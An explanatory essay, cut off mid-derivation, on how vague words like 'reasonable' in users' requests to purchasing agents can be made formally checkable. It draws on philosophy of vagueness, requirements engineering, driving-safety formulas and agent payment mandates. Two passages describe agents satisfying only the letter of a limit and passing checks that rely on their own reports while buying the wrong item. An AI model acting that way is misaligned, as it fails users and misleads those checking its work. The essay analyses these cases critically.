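# Vague words and soft preferences: which parts of a user's request can be checked formally

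## Why some requests are hard to write down exactly

A software agent is a program, today usually built on a language model, that acts on a user's behalf. Users write requests in ordinary language, mixing conditions that a program can test, such as a date or a price, with words like "reasonable" or "soon", which no program can test until someone decides what they mean. Philosophers have puzzled over such words since antiquity, and logicians, linguists and computer scientists have built formal tools for them. Proposals include replacing the vague word with a number, estimating a boundary that the word supposedly already has, acting only on what every acceptable reading supports, working with degrees of truth, treating the word as a preference, and leaving it to judgement in each case.

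Suppose a user writes, "Book me the cheapest reasonable flight to Lisbon that arrives before Thursday's 14:00 meeting, and don't bother the hosts." The agent finds five flights that all land in time.

| Flight | Price | Travel time |
|---|---|---|
| A | €95 | 14 hours |
| B | €110 | 7 hours |
| C | €150 | 5 hours |
| D | €190 | 3 hours |
| E | €420 | 3 hours |

To keep the example small, let "reasonable" concern travel time only, and let a competent speaker be free to put its limit anywhere from 4 to 8 hours. With a limit of 4 hours only D and E qualify, and D is the cheaper. Raise the limit to 5 hours and C wins at €150; raise it to 7 and B wins at €110. The user therefore pays €110, €150 or €190 depending on a number that appears nowhere in the request. (A is too long on any acceptable limit, and E costs more than D without being faster.)

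This now matters in practice because personal agents spend real money. OpenAI's Dots send emails and make purchases through any accounts a user opens to them, and they now come with a $20-a-month subscription (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, Fortune). OpenAI says Dots can also handle travel arrangements, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*.

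### What a program can check

A formal specification is written in a language with exact rules, so that a program can decide whether an outcome meets it. Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend (2026), in *Position*, describe a formal language as one with deterministic rules for which expressions are allowed and what each expression refers to. In their framework, a constraint is a function that returns 1 if a possible outcome satisfies it and 0 if not. The acceptable outcomes are those that satisfy every constraint.

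The arrival condition is easy to write in this form. The program reads the landing time from the flight record, compares it with 14:00 on Thursday, and returns 1 for all five flights. A condition like this, which any acceptable outcome must meet, is called a hard constraint.

"Cheapest" works differently, because no flight is the cheapest taken alone. The word expresses a preference, a ranking of outcomes as better or worse, and the program can find the top of the ranking only when it knows which flights are in the running. The request answers that with "reasonable". Writing *t* for the missing limit, the flight part of the request comes out as follows. Flight *x* is the right one if:

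- arrival(*x*) is before Thursday 14:00;
- duration(*x*) ≤ *t*;
- price(*x*) ≤ price(*y*) for every flight *y* that meets the first two conditions.

Everything here is mechanical except *t*. But the third line depends on the second, so even "cheapest", which looked exact, can't be checked until *t* is chosen. Each acceptable value of *t* is a sharpening of "reasonable", meaning one acceptable way to make the word exact (philosophers say "precisification"). A badly chosen value can make the specification too strict, so that it rejects flights the user would accept, or too loose, so that it admits flights the user would reject.

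"Don't bother the hosts" is harder to write down exactly. A program can test "send the hosts no messages" by inspecting the outbox, but that test doesn't settle whether one short email about a late arrival counts as bothering them. The user would surely also allow some exceptions that the request leaves out.

Even the exact part of the request is incomplete. A flight that lands at 13:55 passes the arrival test but leaves the user at the airport when the meeting starts. Wagner and colleagues deal with this by adding implicit constraints, which the user intends and expects the listener to know; breaking one is as much a failure as breaking a stated constraint. The missing condition might be exact, such as "land by 12:30", so leaving a condition unstated is a different problem from stating it vaguely, as the user did with "reasonable".

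### Vagueness and its neighbours

A word is vague if it has borderline cases, to which it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. Égré (2026), in *Vagueness*, contrasts "Mary has 11 siblings" with "Mary has many siblings". Counting Mary's siblings is enough to check the first sentence, but it may not be enough to check the second.

More information doesn't always settle whether a vague word applies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* entry separates relative borderline cases, which a better method of inquiry would settle, from absolute ones, which no method would. If an agent can't tell whether a flight is reasonable because the airline's page omits the duration, the case is relative, and the agent can look elsewhere. If it knows that the flight takes 6 hours and 30 minutes and still can't tell, the case is absolute, and looking up more won't help. The American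 philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce wrote in 1902 that such uncertainty arises "because the speaker's habits of language were indeterminate".

Vagueness is easy to confuse with several other kinds of inexactness. The first is ambiguity, where a word has separate meanings. "The hosts" might be the people holding the meeting or the couple renting out the flat, and the user can say which she meant without departing from the ordinary meaning of the word. She can't make a vague word precise in the same way. In the encyclopedia's example, a speaker cannot make "child" literally mean "anyone under eighteen" just by intending it. She can stipulate that meaning for some purpose, but her listeners will understand that she is departing from ordinary usage. Égré instead counts vagueness as a form of ambiguity in which the readings lie close together ("taller than 185 cm", "taller than 186 cm"), unlike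 the two unrelated meanings of "bat". Under either classification, the practical difference for an agent is that a user asked "which hosts?" already knows the answer, while one asked "how many hours is reasonable?" may have to make one up.

General words are harmless compared with vague ones. "A flight" covers every airline and every type of aircraft, but it has no borderline cases that matter here, so the agent can pick any flight. Many mathematical terms, such as "prime number", are both general and exact.

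Vague words also depend on context. A seven-hour journey to Lisbon is long from Madrid but remarkably quick from Sydney. More context moves the borderline cases but does not remove them. A person can be borderline tall for a basketball player, and a journey can be borderline reasonable for someone starting from Madrid on a Thursday with a meeting at 14:00. The range of 4 to 8 hours is the vagueness that remains once the context is known.

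Indifference and delegation are both ways of leaving something open on purpose. Wagner and colleagues place them on a "ladder of specification", which orders utterances by how much the speaker spells out. The ladder starts with overspecification, which repeats or stresses what is already plain ("a cat, not a dog"). The next level is full specification, where every relevant detail is explicit, as in program code. The third is pragmatic underspecification, where the speaker has intentions beyond the words and relies on the listener to work them out. The last is indifferent underspecification, where the speaker would be content with any of several outcomes.

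Seat numbers are a plausible case of indifference. If the user does not care where she sits, 14C is as good as 22A. Delegation belongs with pragmatic underspecification. A manager who says "handle the deployment" lists no preferences and trusts the engineer to choose well, but some choices would still be wrong. A user who leaves the fare conditions to her agent may fairly object to a non-refundable ticket for a meeting that has already moved twice. Wagner and colleagues use the term "strong autonomy" when the speaker is indifferent and "weak autonomy" when she delegates. They also allow for latent preferences, which a speaker discovers only when she sees a result, such as a 5 a.m. departure.

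Their own example of indifference, "use any reasonable color scheme", contains a vague word. The speaker is indifferent among the reasonable schemes but would presumably complain about an unreasonable one. A vague word can appear with any of these attitudes. Someone who writes "cheapest reasonable flight" may have a rough limit in mind, may be trusting the agent to find a sensible one, or may not care where the flight time falls between 4 and 8 hours, and the wording is the same in all three cases.

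### One minute at a time

The classic demonstration that vague words resist exact treatment is the sorites paradox, from the Greek word for a heap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) entry traces it to Eubulides, a philosopher of the fourth century BC, who asked how many grains make a heap. For travel time it runs:

1. A journey of 180 minutes is reasonable.
2. For every number *n*, if a journey of *n* minutes is reasonable, so is a journey of *n* + 1 minutes.
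3. Therefore a journey of 840 minutes is reasonable.

The first premise describes flight D and the conclusion describes flight A. Getting from one to the other takes 660 applications of the second premise. Each application seems plausible because nobody thinks that one more minute makes a reasonable journey unreasonable. Philosophers call this feature of vague words tolerance. An agent that reasoned this way would book A for €95. The argument also works in reverse, because we can start from the equally plain fact that 840 minutes is not reasonable, subtract one minute at a time, and conclude that flight D is unreasonable too.

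Most theorists reject the second premise, though for different reasons. Epistemicists hold that "reasonable" has a sharp boundary that nobody can know, so the premise is false at some minute. Supervaluationists consider every way of making the word precise. The premise fails somewhere on each of them, which makes it false, but supervaluationists don't place the boundary at any particular minute. Many contextualists also reject the general premise, and they try to explain why it seems true. On their view, comparing two journeys shifts the context so that the boundary never falls between them.

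Degree theorists, who let statements be partly true, say that each step is true or very nearly so, but that the small shortfalls add up. Whether this makes a premise less than true or the reasoning invalid depends on how they define validity, and they disagree about that. *Vagueness* (Varzi, 2003) also records the drastic option of denying the first premise, on the grounds that vague words are incoherent and apply to nothing. No flight would then be reasonable, so the agent couldn't book one. Bertrand Russell avoided the paradox by saying that logic applies only to precise languages, but this means logic doesn't apply to most of what people say.

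Whether or not the second premise holds up in logic, it describes fairly well how a user reacts to cases, which makes the agent's task difficult. If two flights are identical except that one takes 5 hours and the other 5 hours and 1 minute, the user will find it silly to accept one and refuse the other. But any fixed value of *t* requires the agent to do this for some pair of flights. The ends of the acceptable range are no firmer in real speech. The encyclopedia's entry on vagueness points out that people are as unsure when twilight begins as they are about where day ends, so "borderline case" has borderline cases of its own. The figures of 4 and 8 hours are stipulations that make the example computable, and real users don't supply them.

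### Why people speak vaguely at all

Despite all this trouble, people use vague words even when they only want to be understood. The economist Barton Lipman has been asking why since 1999. *Why is Language Vague?* (Lipman, 2025), the current version of his paper on the question, has "I don't know." as its entire abstract.

Lipman's puzzle comes from a simple game. One player observes a fact, such as a man's height, and sends a message. The other hears the message but does not see the fact, and then acts. Both receive the same payoff, so neither has a reason to mislead. If the speaker always uses the same word for the same observation, each word corresponds to a definite set of observations and is in that sense precise. Lipman represents vagueness mainly by letting the speaker randomise, so that she sometimes describes a man of middling height as tall and sometimes does not. The expected payoff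 of a random strategy is an average of the payoffs of the fixed strategies it mixes. An average cannot exceed its largest member, so some fixed strategy does at least as well. The same holds for the listener, so where a best payoff exists, the players can reach it with a precise language, however few words they have.

In Lipman's illustration, a listener has to pick up Mr X at the airport. The listener can see who is taller than whom but cannot measure anyone, and the speaker has only two words to describe Mr X. The best language uses one word when Mr X is below the population's median height and the other when he is above it, and the listener then approaches the shortest or tallest person in sight. With two other people waiting and heights spread evenly, the listener finds Mr X 58.3% of the time, compared with about 43% in a rival equilibrium that involves randomising. By this reasoning,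 a user who shares her agent's aims should state her limit, such as "at most 5 hours", because writing "reasonable" instead could only make the result worse.

Lipman argues that the obvious objections to precise words are weaker than they seem. A speaker who cannot measure heights exactly can form probability estimates and sort them into precise classes. The language can give "tall" one cut-off for newborns and another for basketball players. People may be unable to learn a cut-off from examples, but for height they could look it up in a dictionary and use a tape measure. Lipman still does not recommend precision. He finds it far-fetched that every society in history has put up with a pointless loss, and concludes that the standard models leave something out.

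Researchers disagree about what vague words leave out. Égré, Spector and colleagues (2020), in *On the Optimality of Vagueness*, proved that a listener can learn more from a vague word than from any precise interval, but they were unsure how this fitted with Lipman's theorem. Égré and Spector (2024) reconciled the two in *Explaining vague language*. They count a word as vague if its meaning contains an open threshold, whether or not the speaker randomises. They imagine a speaker who thinks that about 40 people attended an event. She gives 40 a probability of 64%, gives 30 and 50 16% each, and cannot exclude anything from 10 to 70. The tightest interval she can honestly assert is "between 10 and 70", which leaves the listener thinking all those numbers equally likely. "Around 40" gives him a distribution that peaks at 40. Measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly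 one probability distribution stands in for another, his beliefs are 0.65 away from hers after the vague phrase and 0.89 away after the precise one.

Likewise, if the user requesting the flight is unsure of her limit, "reasonable" lets the agent infer that 5 hours is more likely to suit her than 7, an inference that "at most 8 hours" would not support. Lipman replies that she could do better still by stating her probabilities outright. Égré and Spector accept this, and say that a full account must include the effort such cumbersome messages require. That seems right, and it shifts the explanation from the meaning of vague words to the effort of using precise ones.

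Other replies change the question somewhat. Lim and Wu, in *Vague language and context dependence*, broaden vagueness to include words whose meaning depends on context. They show that such language arises in the best equilibria of many ordinary conversations, and they find in laboratory experiments that people use it to convey information effectively. This explains context dependence better than it explains borderline cases. Van Deemter (2009), in *Utility and Language Generation*, distinguishes why languages contain vague words from when a speaker should use one. An agent's user faces only the second question, since English already contains vague words such as "reasonable".

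Lipman's own suggestions may fit her situation best. One is that contracts often require "appropriate care" or "all due speed" because the parties fear that an exact clause would trap them in circumstances they cannot yet imagine. "Don't bother the hosts" also leaves room for unforeseen circumstances. His most ambitious suggestion is that people's view of the world, including their own preferences, is itself vague, rather than precise but vaguely reported. He knows of no model that captures this.

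Wagner and colleagues ask when ordinary language stops being the efficient way to specify something. They use a measure called task specificity, σ, which is roughly how many bits of information about the intended result the user must convey to get an acceptable outcome. When all outcomes are equally likely, σ is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of possible outcomes to acceptable ones. If only one of the five flights will do, σ is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. If any of three will do, it is about 0.7 bits.

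A description in ordinary language needs at least σ + Δ bits, where Δ, the translation gap, is the overhead of using a language made for every subject to describe one. Writing out the finished product directly takes H + R bits: its whole information content H, plus the redundancy R of the notation. The two costs meet at

σ* = H + R − Δ.

Ordinary language can be the shorter route only below σ*, because there it can skip details that don't matter. The extreme case is a picture in which every pixel must be correct. An image of 250 by 250 pixels can take 1.5 million bits, so at 5 bits per character, a text that could specify any such image would need 300,000 characters, about the length of a novel.

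The theorem assumes that the first attempt succeeds, and it leaves out the effort of learning a formal notation. A more serious limit for the flight request is that the formal route in the proof is the complete product, such as the code or the pixels, whereas a formal specification as used above is only a condition the product must meet. "At most 5 hours" is such a condition, and it is hardly longer than "reasonable", so length cannot be why the user didn't give a number. To give one, she would have had to decide, before seeing any fares, how many hours of her Thursday she would give up to save €40.

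## Replacing the vague word with a measurable limit

A user who never decided how many hours she would give up can choose a limit now or accept one that someone else proposes. She then writes it down and holds the agent to the number instead of the word. A limit of 5 hours completes the flight specification and selects C, while a limit of 8 hours selects B.

"At most 5 hours" can replace "reasonable" without meaning the same thing. In 1950, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the term explication for replacing an inexact everyday concept with an exact one, as physicists did when they replaced "warm" with temperature. He wanted the new concept to be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful and simple, but accepted that the two would differ in places. An explication can therefore be better or worse for its purpose, but not true or false. "At most 5 hours" does fairly well because it agrees with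 "reasonable" on the clear cases, ruling out the 14-hour flight and admitting the 3-hour ones. "At most 10 hours" is just as exact but a poor replacement, since it admits 9-hour journeys that no competent speaker would call reasonable.

The reasons for fixing a limit are mostly practical. A program can compare a duration with 5 hours, and any two programs that read the same flight record will get the same answer. The agent can use the number to filter its search, and the user sees it before the agent spends her money. A written limit also makes clear who is responsible for a bad result. If the agent books B under a 5-hour limit, it has broken its instructions. If it books C and the user finds the journey unbearable, the person who set the limit chose the wrong one. With only the word "reasonable" in the instruction, either complaint would lead to an argument about what the word means.

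### From softgoals to fit criteria

Software engineers have had this problem for decades, because clients ask for systems that are "secure", "fast" or "easy to use". Requirements engineers, who work out what a system should do before anyone builds it, call these non-functional requirements, or NFRs. Lawrence Chung, John Mylopoulos and colleagues built the NFR Framework around them. Its central idea is the softgoal, a goal with no clear-cut test of whether a design meets it. No system is 100% maintainable, but a design can follow enough good maintenance practices that its users consider it easy to maintain. Chung and his colleagues call such a goal "satisficed", using the economist Herbert Simon's term for settling on a good enough option.

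An engineer using the framework draws a graph. "Easy to use" sits at the top and breaks down into narrower softgoals, such as "easy to learn". Below these come design decisions, and the engineer marks how each one affects each softgoal. Storing the customer's card details, for instance, makes a system easier to use but less secure. The engineer then works upwards through the graph to see which softgoals have enough support, and decides what to do where they conflict. The finished graph records why the team preferred one design to another, but it doesn't give a tester anything to measure.

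In Suzanne and James Robertson's Volere method, the analyst gives each requirement a fit criterion, a measurement used to decide whether a product meets it. "The booking site shall be easy for newcomers" might get the criterion "nine out of ten first-time users book a return flight within five minutes, without help". The analyst keeps the original sentence and the reason for it beside the criterion, so that if the number later gives silly results, someone can see what it was for and change it.

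In 2014 Feng-Lin Li, Mylopoulos and colleagues proposed a formal language for this kind of work and tried it on 370 requirements from 15 projects. In their language, a non-functional requirement names a quality, such as travel time, and the range of acceptable values, such as 0 to 5 hours. They add operators for how fully a solution must meet the requirement. Universality sets the share of cases that must meet it, as in "95% of searches must finish within two seconds". Gradability allows a near miss to count, so a journey of 5 hours and 10 minutes might nearly meet a 5-hour limit. Agreement sets the share of people who must accept that the requirement holds, as in "80% of users call the interface simple".

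The agreement operator is the most interesting of these for vague words because it counts the people who would call something "simple" without defining the word. Suppose travellers' limits for a reasonable journey were spread evenly between 4 and 8 hours. All of them would accept a 3-hour flight, 75% would accept 5 hours, and 25% would accept 7. An agent that needs 80% agreement would then book D for €190, and one that needs 70% would book C for €150. A percentage has replaced the number of hours in the specification, and someone still has to choose it. (How travellers' limits are actually spread is an empirical question for a later section.) The operator suits a product with thousands of users better than it suits one traveller, whose limit may be very different from the majority's.

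A follow-up from 2015, *From Stakeholder Requirements to Formal Specifications*, breaks the translation into small refinement steps that end in a measurable specification. According to the paper, clients' requirements are often unattainable as well as vague, and the specification should be one that designers can satisfy in practice. A measurable limit can still be unattainable. For example, no flight in the table would meet a limit of 2 hours.

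### A safe distance in metres

Traffic rules tell drivers to keep a safe distance from the car in front, and courts decide afterwards whether they did. A self-driving car needs the answer while it is moving. In 2017 Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance and self-driving systems, published Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formulas for phrases like "safe distance".

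Their definition of a safe gap imagines a bad moment. The front car brakes as hard as it is ever expected to. The rear car goes on accelerating until its response time is over, and then brakes at some guaranteed minimum rate until it stops. The gap is safe if the cars still don't touch. The smallest such gap is

d = *v*ᵣρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v*ᵣ + *a*ρ)² / 2*b* − *v*𝒻² / 2*B*,

or zero if the sum is negative. Here *v*ᵣ and *v*𝒻 are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, *a* is its greatest acceleration during that time, *b* is the braking it can be relied on to manage, and *B* is the hardest braking to expect from the front car. The first two terms give the distance that the rear car covers before it starts to brake. The third is its stopping distance from the speed it has reached by then. The last is the front car's own stopping distance, which comes off the total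 because the front car keeps moving forward while it brakes.

If two cars are both travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with ρ = 1 second, *a* = 2, *b* = 4 and *B* = 8 metres per second squared, the formula gives 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres. So a gap of 60 metres is safe and 50 is not, and an on-board computer can check this many times a second.

The safe distance also depends on how hard the front car is assumed to brake. If *B* is 5 instead of 8, the last term grows from 25 to 40 metres and the safe distance shrinks to 41.5, so the 50-metre gap now passes. Some cars on a dry road can brake harder than 8, but a car designed to assume the worst about everything would leave enormous gaps for others to cut into. The usual standard is therefore what other drivers might "reasonably foreseeably" do. IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard from the engineering association IEEE, lists the kinds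 of assumption about other road users that a safety model has to include, such as their greatest braking and acceleration, but it does not set the values. A developer or regulator still has to decide what is reasonable, now for the parameters instead of the distance.

The formula still helps, because two people who disagree about whether a gap was safe can now find out which parameter they disagree about, and brake tests and traffic data provide evidence about most of the parameters. The formula's form also follows from its purpose, which is to avoid a collision. Some of the user's conditions on the flight have a similar purpose. She could derive "land by 12:30" from the time it takes to leave the airport and cross Lisbon, but "at most 5 hours" only expresses how much travelling she will put up with.

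### Limits that a user can sign

Payment companies are now building this approach into the systems agents use to spend money. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025, and work to standardise it continues in the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards. The current version is 0.2. *ActWithin* (2026), a proposal for limiting wrong payments when an agent pays many bills at once, is based on that version as documented on 20 November 2026.

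According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, trust in an agent cannot rest only on interpreting a language model's output. If the user is present, she approves the final purchase herself. If she wants the agent to buy in her absence, she signs an "open mandate", a list of conditions that a later purchase must meet. She signs it on a "trusted surface", an interface that contains no language model and that checks her identity, for instance by fingerprint. When the agent finds something to buy, it signs a "closed mandate" for that specific purchase. The merchant checks the purchase against the conditions on goods and sellers, and the company that supplies the payment credential checks the payment against the conditions on money. These checks must run in deterministic code, even at a company that uses a language model for everything else.

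One of the documentation's examples of a purchase in the user's absence is a request to "buy 2 tickets to this concert as soon as they become available", close to the main stage, for no more than $1,000. AP2's mandates can enforce only the parts of this request that their constraints cover. The *Payment Mandate* has constraints on the amount, total budget, payee, payment instrument and date, among others. The *Checkout Mandate* covers the goods and defines only two constraints: a list of allowed merchants, and a list of acceptable items with quantities, which the merchant matches by product ID.

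| Part of the request | Constraint in AP2 v0.2 |
|---|---|
| at most $1,000 | maximum amount, written as 100000 cents |
| 2 tickets | item quantity |
| this concert | IDs of acceptable items |
| close to the main stage | none |

The spending limit is secure, because a payment of $1,001 would fail. The agent must enter the limit in cents, though, and entering 1000 would set it at $10. The documentation's short example for this constraint gives a maximum of 100.50, although its schema requires a whole number of cents. The seating preference has no field. The agent could list the ID of every seat in the first ten rows, and the merchant's code would then reject a seat in row 11. But the agent would need the IDs before the tickets go on sale, and it would have to decide that "close" means ten rows. AP2's scope excludes how an agent works out what the user wants. To protect the user at that point,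 the agent must repeat back what it believes it should buy, and she must approve it.

Developers may add new constraint types if they supply a name, a data format and an evaluation algorithm. "Close to the stage" could therefore become a constraint only after someone had defined how to compute it, for example as "at most 30 metres from the stage".

AP2's *Agent Authorization* also covers cases that the code cannot decide. If the checking party doesn't recognise a constraint in the mandate, or cannot verify that the purchase meets it, it returns the error "unresolved_constraint". The parties may then bring the user back to approve the purchase directly. A mandate that plainly doesn't authorise the purchase produces a different error, "invalid_mandate", which ends the attempt. This division is sensible, but it doesn't catch vagueness itself. Two tickets in row 40 raise no error if the mandate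 doesn't mention rows. The merchant can also call the user back when it is unsure that it can meet her needs, for instance because she did not name a specific product, but this safeguard relies on the party that gains from the sale.

The flight request has a similar problem to the concert request. AP2 v0.2 has no constraint for travel time or landing time, so once the user has settled on a limit of 5 hours, the agent has to list C, D and E as acceptable items. This list doesn't capture "cheapest". The merchant checks a single purchase against it, and if the agent pays €420 for E, the list doesn't show that C was available for €150. A maximum of €150 would prevent this, but someone would have to look up the fares first to know to set that figure.

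Mastercard has a similar system called Verifiable Intent, a signed record of what a user authorised, which it developed with Google and aligned with AP2. Fourez (2026) introduced it in March in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*. The specification's README, Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), separates machine-enforceable fields from descriptive ones. Amount, payee and merchant are machine-enforceable, and software verifies them when the agent makes the purchase. Product name, brand, colour and size are descriptive and "provide informational context".

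Exact wording does not always make a term enforceable. A shoe size is as exact as a price, but it is only descriptive, even though Fourez gives buying an item "in the right size" as an example of what people will ask of agents. Size becomes enforceable only if it is part of a product ID, as in AP2's sample ID for a gold trainer, which ends in "womens_9_0". A typical autonomous request in Mastercard's README is for a racket and "some balls" under $300 from a named shop. The price and the shop are enforceable as written, but someone has to replace "some" with a number.

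In *Verifiable Intent — environment.\* Constraint Family*, an extension proposed from outside Mastercard, Borthwick and Msebenzi (2026) write that the specification's existing constraints cover what the agent may buy, from whom, for how much, and how it may pay. They add that a checking program must reject any open mandate containing a constraint type it does not recognize, because "an unevaluable constraint in an open mandate leaves agent authority unbounded". A user therefore can't just include "reasonable" in the signed conditions. The user has to replace the word with something computable or leave it outside the mandate, where no payment check will test it.

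### What goes wrong around a fixed limit

The obvious objection, which the sorites paradox raises, is that one minute should not decide the matter. If C took a minute longer, a 5-hour limit would cost the user €40. Defenders can point out that the law also uses sharp limits. A fixed voting age is easy to check, and officials can't bend it for their friends, even though nobody thinks people become wise enough to vote overnight.

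For the flight request, small changes in the limit usually don't change which flight is selected. Any limit from 5 hours to just under 7, which is half the acceptable range, selects C, because no flight in the table takes longer than 5 hours and less than 7. Limits from 4 to just under 5 select D, and limits from 7 to 8 select B. The user doesn't need to know whether her limit is 5 hours and 20 minutes or 6 hours and 10, because she only has to choose between three flights. This works less well on a busy route, where dozens of flights fill the gaps. It also requires seeing the flights before setting the limit, which a company writing next year's travel policy can't do. The company has to accept that some bookings will fall just on the wrong side of its limit.

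Satisfying only the letter of a request is a more serious problem, because following the request leads the agent to it. In the table, longer journeys never cost more than shorter ones, so an agent that looks for the lowest price will always choose the longest journey that the limit allows. A user who says "8 hours" may mean that 8 hours is the most she could bear, but the agent will book the 7-hour flight to save €40 over the 5-hour one. An agent will tend to end up near the limit whenever it minimises one quantity subject to a limit on another and the two trade off.

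An agent can also stay within every limit and buy the wrong thing. *RAILS* (2026), a proposal for settling disputes over agents' purchases, gives an invented example. A user signs a Verifiable Intent mandate with a set of approved merchants and a price ceiling of $60. The agent buys the wrong variant of the product, but from an approved merchant and for less than $60, and every check on the credentials passes. A further check that the purchase matches the order also passes, because it relies on the agent's own report. The final decision is that the agent complied with its mandate but failed to perform the task, and that the agent is at fault. Signed limits therefore don't divide responsibility as neatly as their defenders hope. To blame this agent, whoever settles the dispute needs some record of what the user wanted beyond what she signed.

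Events that nobody wrote a condition for cause the same trouble. Borthwick and Msebenzi describe an agent with a valid mandate to buy shares on an exchange that has halted trading. The purchase should not go ahead. They propose that a party outside the transaction sign a statement that the market is open, which the checking program would read before the payment proceeds. The flight user could similarly add "only if the meeting is still on", but each new condition covers only a failure that somebody has thought of.

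The best reply is to claim only that the signed numbers limit the damage. A $1,000 cap doesn't describe good seats, but it guarantees that bad seats will cost no more than $1,000, even if the agent misunderstands everything else. Something other than the payment check then judges how well the agent did the rest of the job. This narrower claim suits the payment standards better than the claim that a mandate captures what the user wants.

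Somebody also has to choose the number. Under AP2, the agent drafts the conditions and the user signs them. If the agent proposes "at most 5 hours" and she taps "approve" without thinking about it, she has authorized a limit that a language model chose. The question of who should choose also arises on the road, where the value of *B* determines how closely a car may follow other people, who have no say in it.

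Defenders of fixed limits reply that an agent with no stated limit still acts as if it had one. If it books C, it has treated 5 hours as acceptable and passed over a 7-hour flight that was €40 cheaper, as if the limit lay somewhere from 5 hours to just under 7. A written number at least lets the user object before the agent spends the money.

That reply is convincing if the user had no limit until somebody picked one. If she already had a limit, even one she couldn't have stated, "5 hours" is a guess about it and can be wrong.

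## Treating the boundary as real but unknown, and estimating it

Epistemicists would say that the user's vague word already has an exact limit, even if she has never thought of one and nobody can know where it is. The Stoic Chrysippus held an early version of this view in the third century BC, and the philosopher Timothy Williamson gave the best-known modern defence of it in *Vagueness* (1994).

### A line that nobody can find

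The main attraction of epistemicism is that it keeps classical logic. "Flight B is reasonable" is either true or false, and the sorites has a false premise. Williamson also argues that the alternative is contradictory. Suppose "B is reasonable" is neither true nor false. If B were reasonable, the sentence would be true, and if B were not reasonable, it would be false. So B is neither reasonable nor not reasonable, which is a contradiction. Opponents usually reply that "B is reasonable" and "it is true that B is reasonable" aren't always interchangeable in borderline cases.

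Wright (1995) says in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness* that epistemicists must explain why anyone should believe that the sharp lines exist and why nobody can find them. Williamson answers the second question with his margin-for-error argument. Suppose the limit is in fact 380 minutes, and a traveller says that a 379-minute journey is reasonable.

1. People know something only if they could not easily have been wrong about it. A poker player who correctly guesses that the next hand will be a royal flush didn't know it.
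2. The meaning of "reasonable" depends on how its speakers use it, and they could easily have used it slightly differently. The limit would then have been, say, 378 minutes.
3. The traveller would not have noticed this difference and would still have called the 379-minute journey reasonable.
4. That judgement would have been wrong. As things stand the traveller is right, but only by luck, and so doesn't know that the journey is reasonable.

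The same is true of any journey close to the limit, so nobody can know where the limit is. The traveller does know that 180 minutes is reasonable, because the word "reasonable" would still apply to it after any small change in usage.

The poker example comes from Collins (2018), *On the Borders of Vagueness and the Vagueness of Borders*, which explains the argument through eyesight, saying that someone looking at a heap of sand wouldn't notice if it had a few grains fewer. The argument doesn't depend on eyesight, so it still applies to the flights, whose durations are on record to the minute. Williamson says in *Reply to Yli-Vakkuri* that the errors that matter for vagueness are those in which the facts stay the same and the meaning of the word shifts slightly.

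The argument also helps explain why the sorites is tempting. On Williamson's view, if someone knows that a journey of *n* minutes is reasonable, then a journey of *n* + 1 minutes is reasonable too. This is easy to mistake for the false premise that if a journey of *n* minutes is reasonable, so is one of *n* + 1 minutes. Williamson's principle doesn't show that flight A is reasonable, because each further step requires knowing that the longer journey is reasonable, and no one knows this for journeys just under the limit.

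Magidor and Kearns (2008), in *Epistemicism about vagueness and meta-linguistic safety*, assume for most of their paper that hidden lines exist, but find this explanation of why they are hidden unsatisfactory. *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness* objects that it explains too little, because people are unsure throughout the borderline area, not only at the hidden line. The user hesitates over everything from 4 to 8 hours. To explain hesitation across that whole range, a change in usage too slight to notice would have to move the limit by hours.

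The main objection is that nothing in how people use the word "reasonable" seems to pick out 380 minutes over 381 as the boundary. Williamson replies that meaning depends on use, so two words can't differ in meaning unless people use them differently, and that the whole pattern of use fixes the line. He doesn't think the majority's judgment settles it, because most speakers could misjudge who is thin if clothing misled them. In his view there is "no algorithm" for getting from use to meaning, and our lack of one doesn't show that there is no line. Where usage is evenly balanced, he treats a statement applying the word as false by default.

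This answer makes epistemicism consistent, but hardly more believable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the sorites points out that the rule that determines a word's boundaries from its use must itself be unknowable, because we could recognise the right rule only by checking that it gave the right boundaries. Collins adds the legal philosopher Timothy Endicott's objection that it is also vague whose use counts. Students and executives probably differ over what counts as a reasonable journey, and the user may belong to several groups with different habits.

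An agent can't compute anything from an unknowable fact about English. The philosopher Delia Graff Fara's version of epistemicism is more useful here. She ties the sharp boundary to the speaker's interests and says that it moves as those interests change, so the speaker can never locate it. An agent can at least gather evidence about its user's interests.

### Inferring the limit from the word

An agent can assign probabilities to the limit without deciding whether Williamson is right. It only needs some quantity to be uncertain about, such as the longest journey this user would accept without complaint.

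Daniel Lassiter and Noah Goodman showed in 2013 how a listener might estimate such a limit from the choice of word. In their model, a listener who hears that a person is "tall" jointly estimates the person's height *x* and the threshold *t* for counting as tall. The listener starts with P(*x*), the distribution of heights in the comparison class, such as adult men. G(*t*) is the share of that class with height at least *t*.

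The model begins with an imaginary literal listener, L₀, who already knows the threshold and simply rules out everyone below it:

L₀(*x* | "tall", *t*) = P(*x*) / G(*t*) if *x* ≥ *t*, and 0 otherwise.

A speaker, S₁, knows the height and chooses what to say. An utterance *u* is better the more probability it leads L₀ to give the true height, minus a cost C(*u*) for the effort of saying it:

S₁(*u* | *x*, *t*) ∝ exp(α[log L₀(*x* | *u*, *t*) − C(*u*)]).

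The number α sets how reliably the speaker picks the better option. The real listener, L₁, then reasons backwards from the utterance to the height and threshold that would best explain it:

L₁(*x*, *t* | *u*) ∝ P(*x*) · P(*t*) · S₁(*u* | *x*, *t*).

P(*t*) can be flat, so the listener needs no prior opinion about the threshold. If it were very low, "tall" would exclude almost nobody and the speaker would hardly have bothered to say it. If it were very high, the person described would probably not have reached it. When the speaker's only alternative is to say nothing, at no cost, the equations reduce to

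P(*t* | "tall") ∝ G(*t*) / (1 + exp(αC) · G(*t*)ᵅ).

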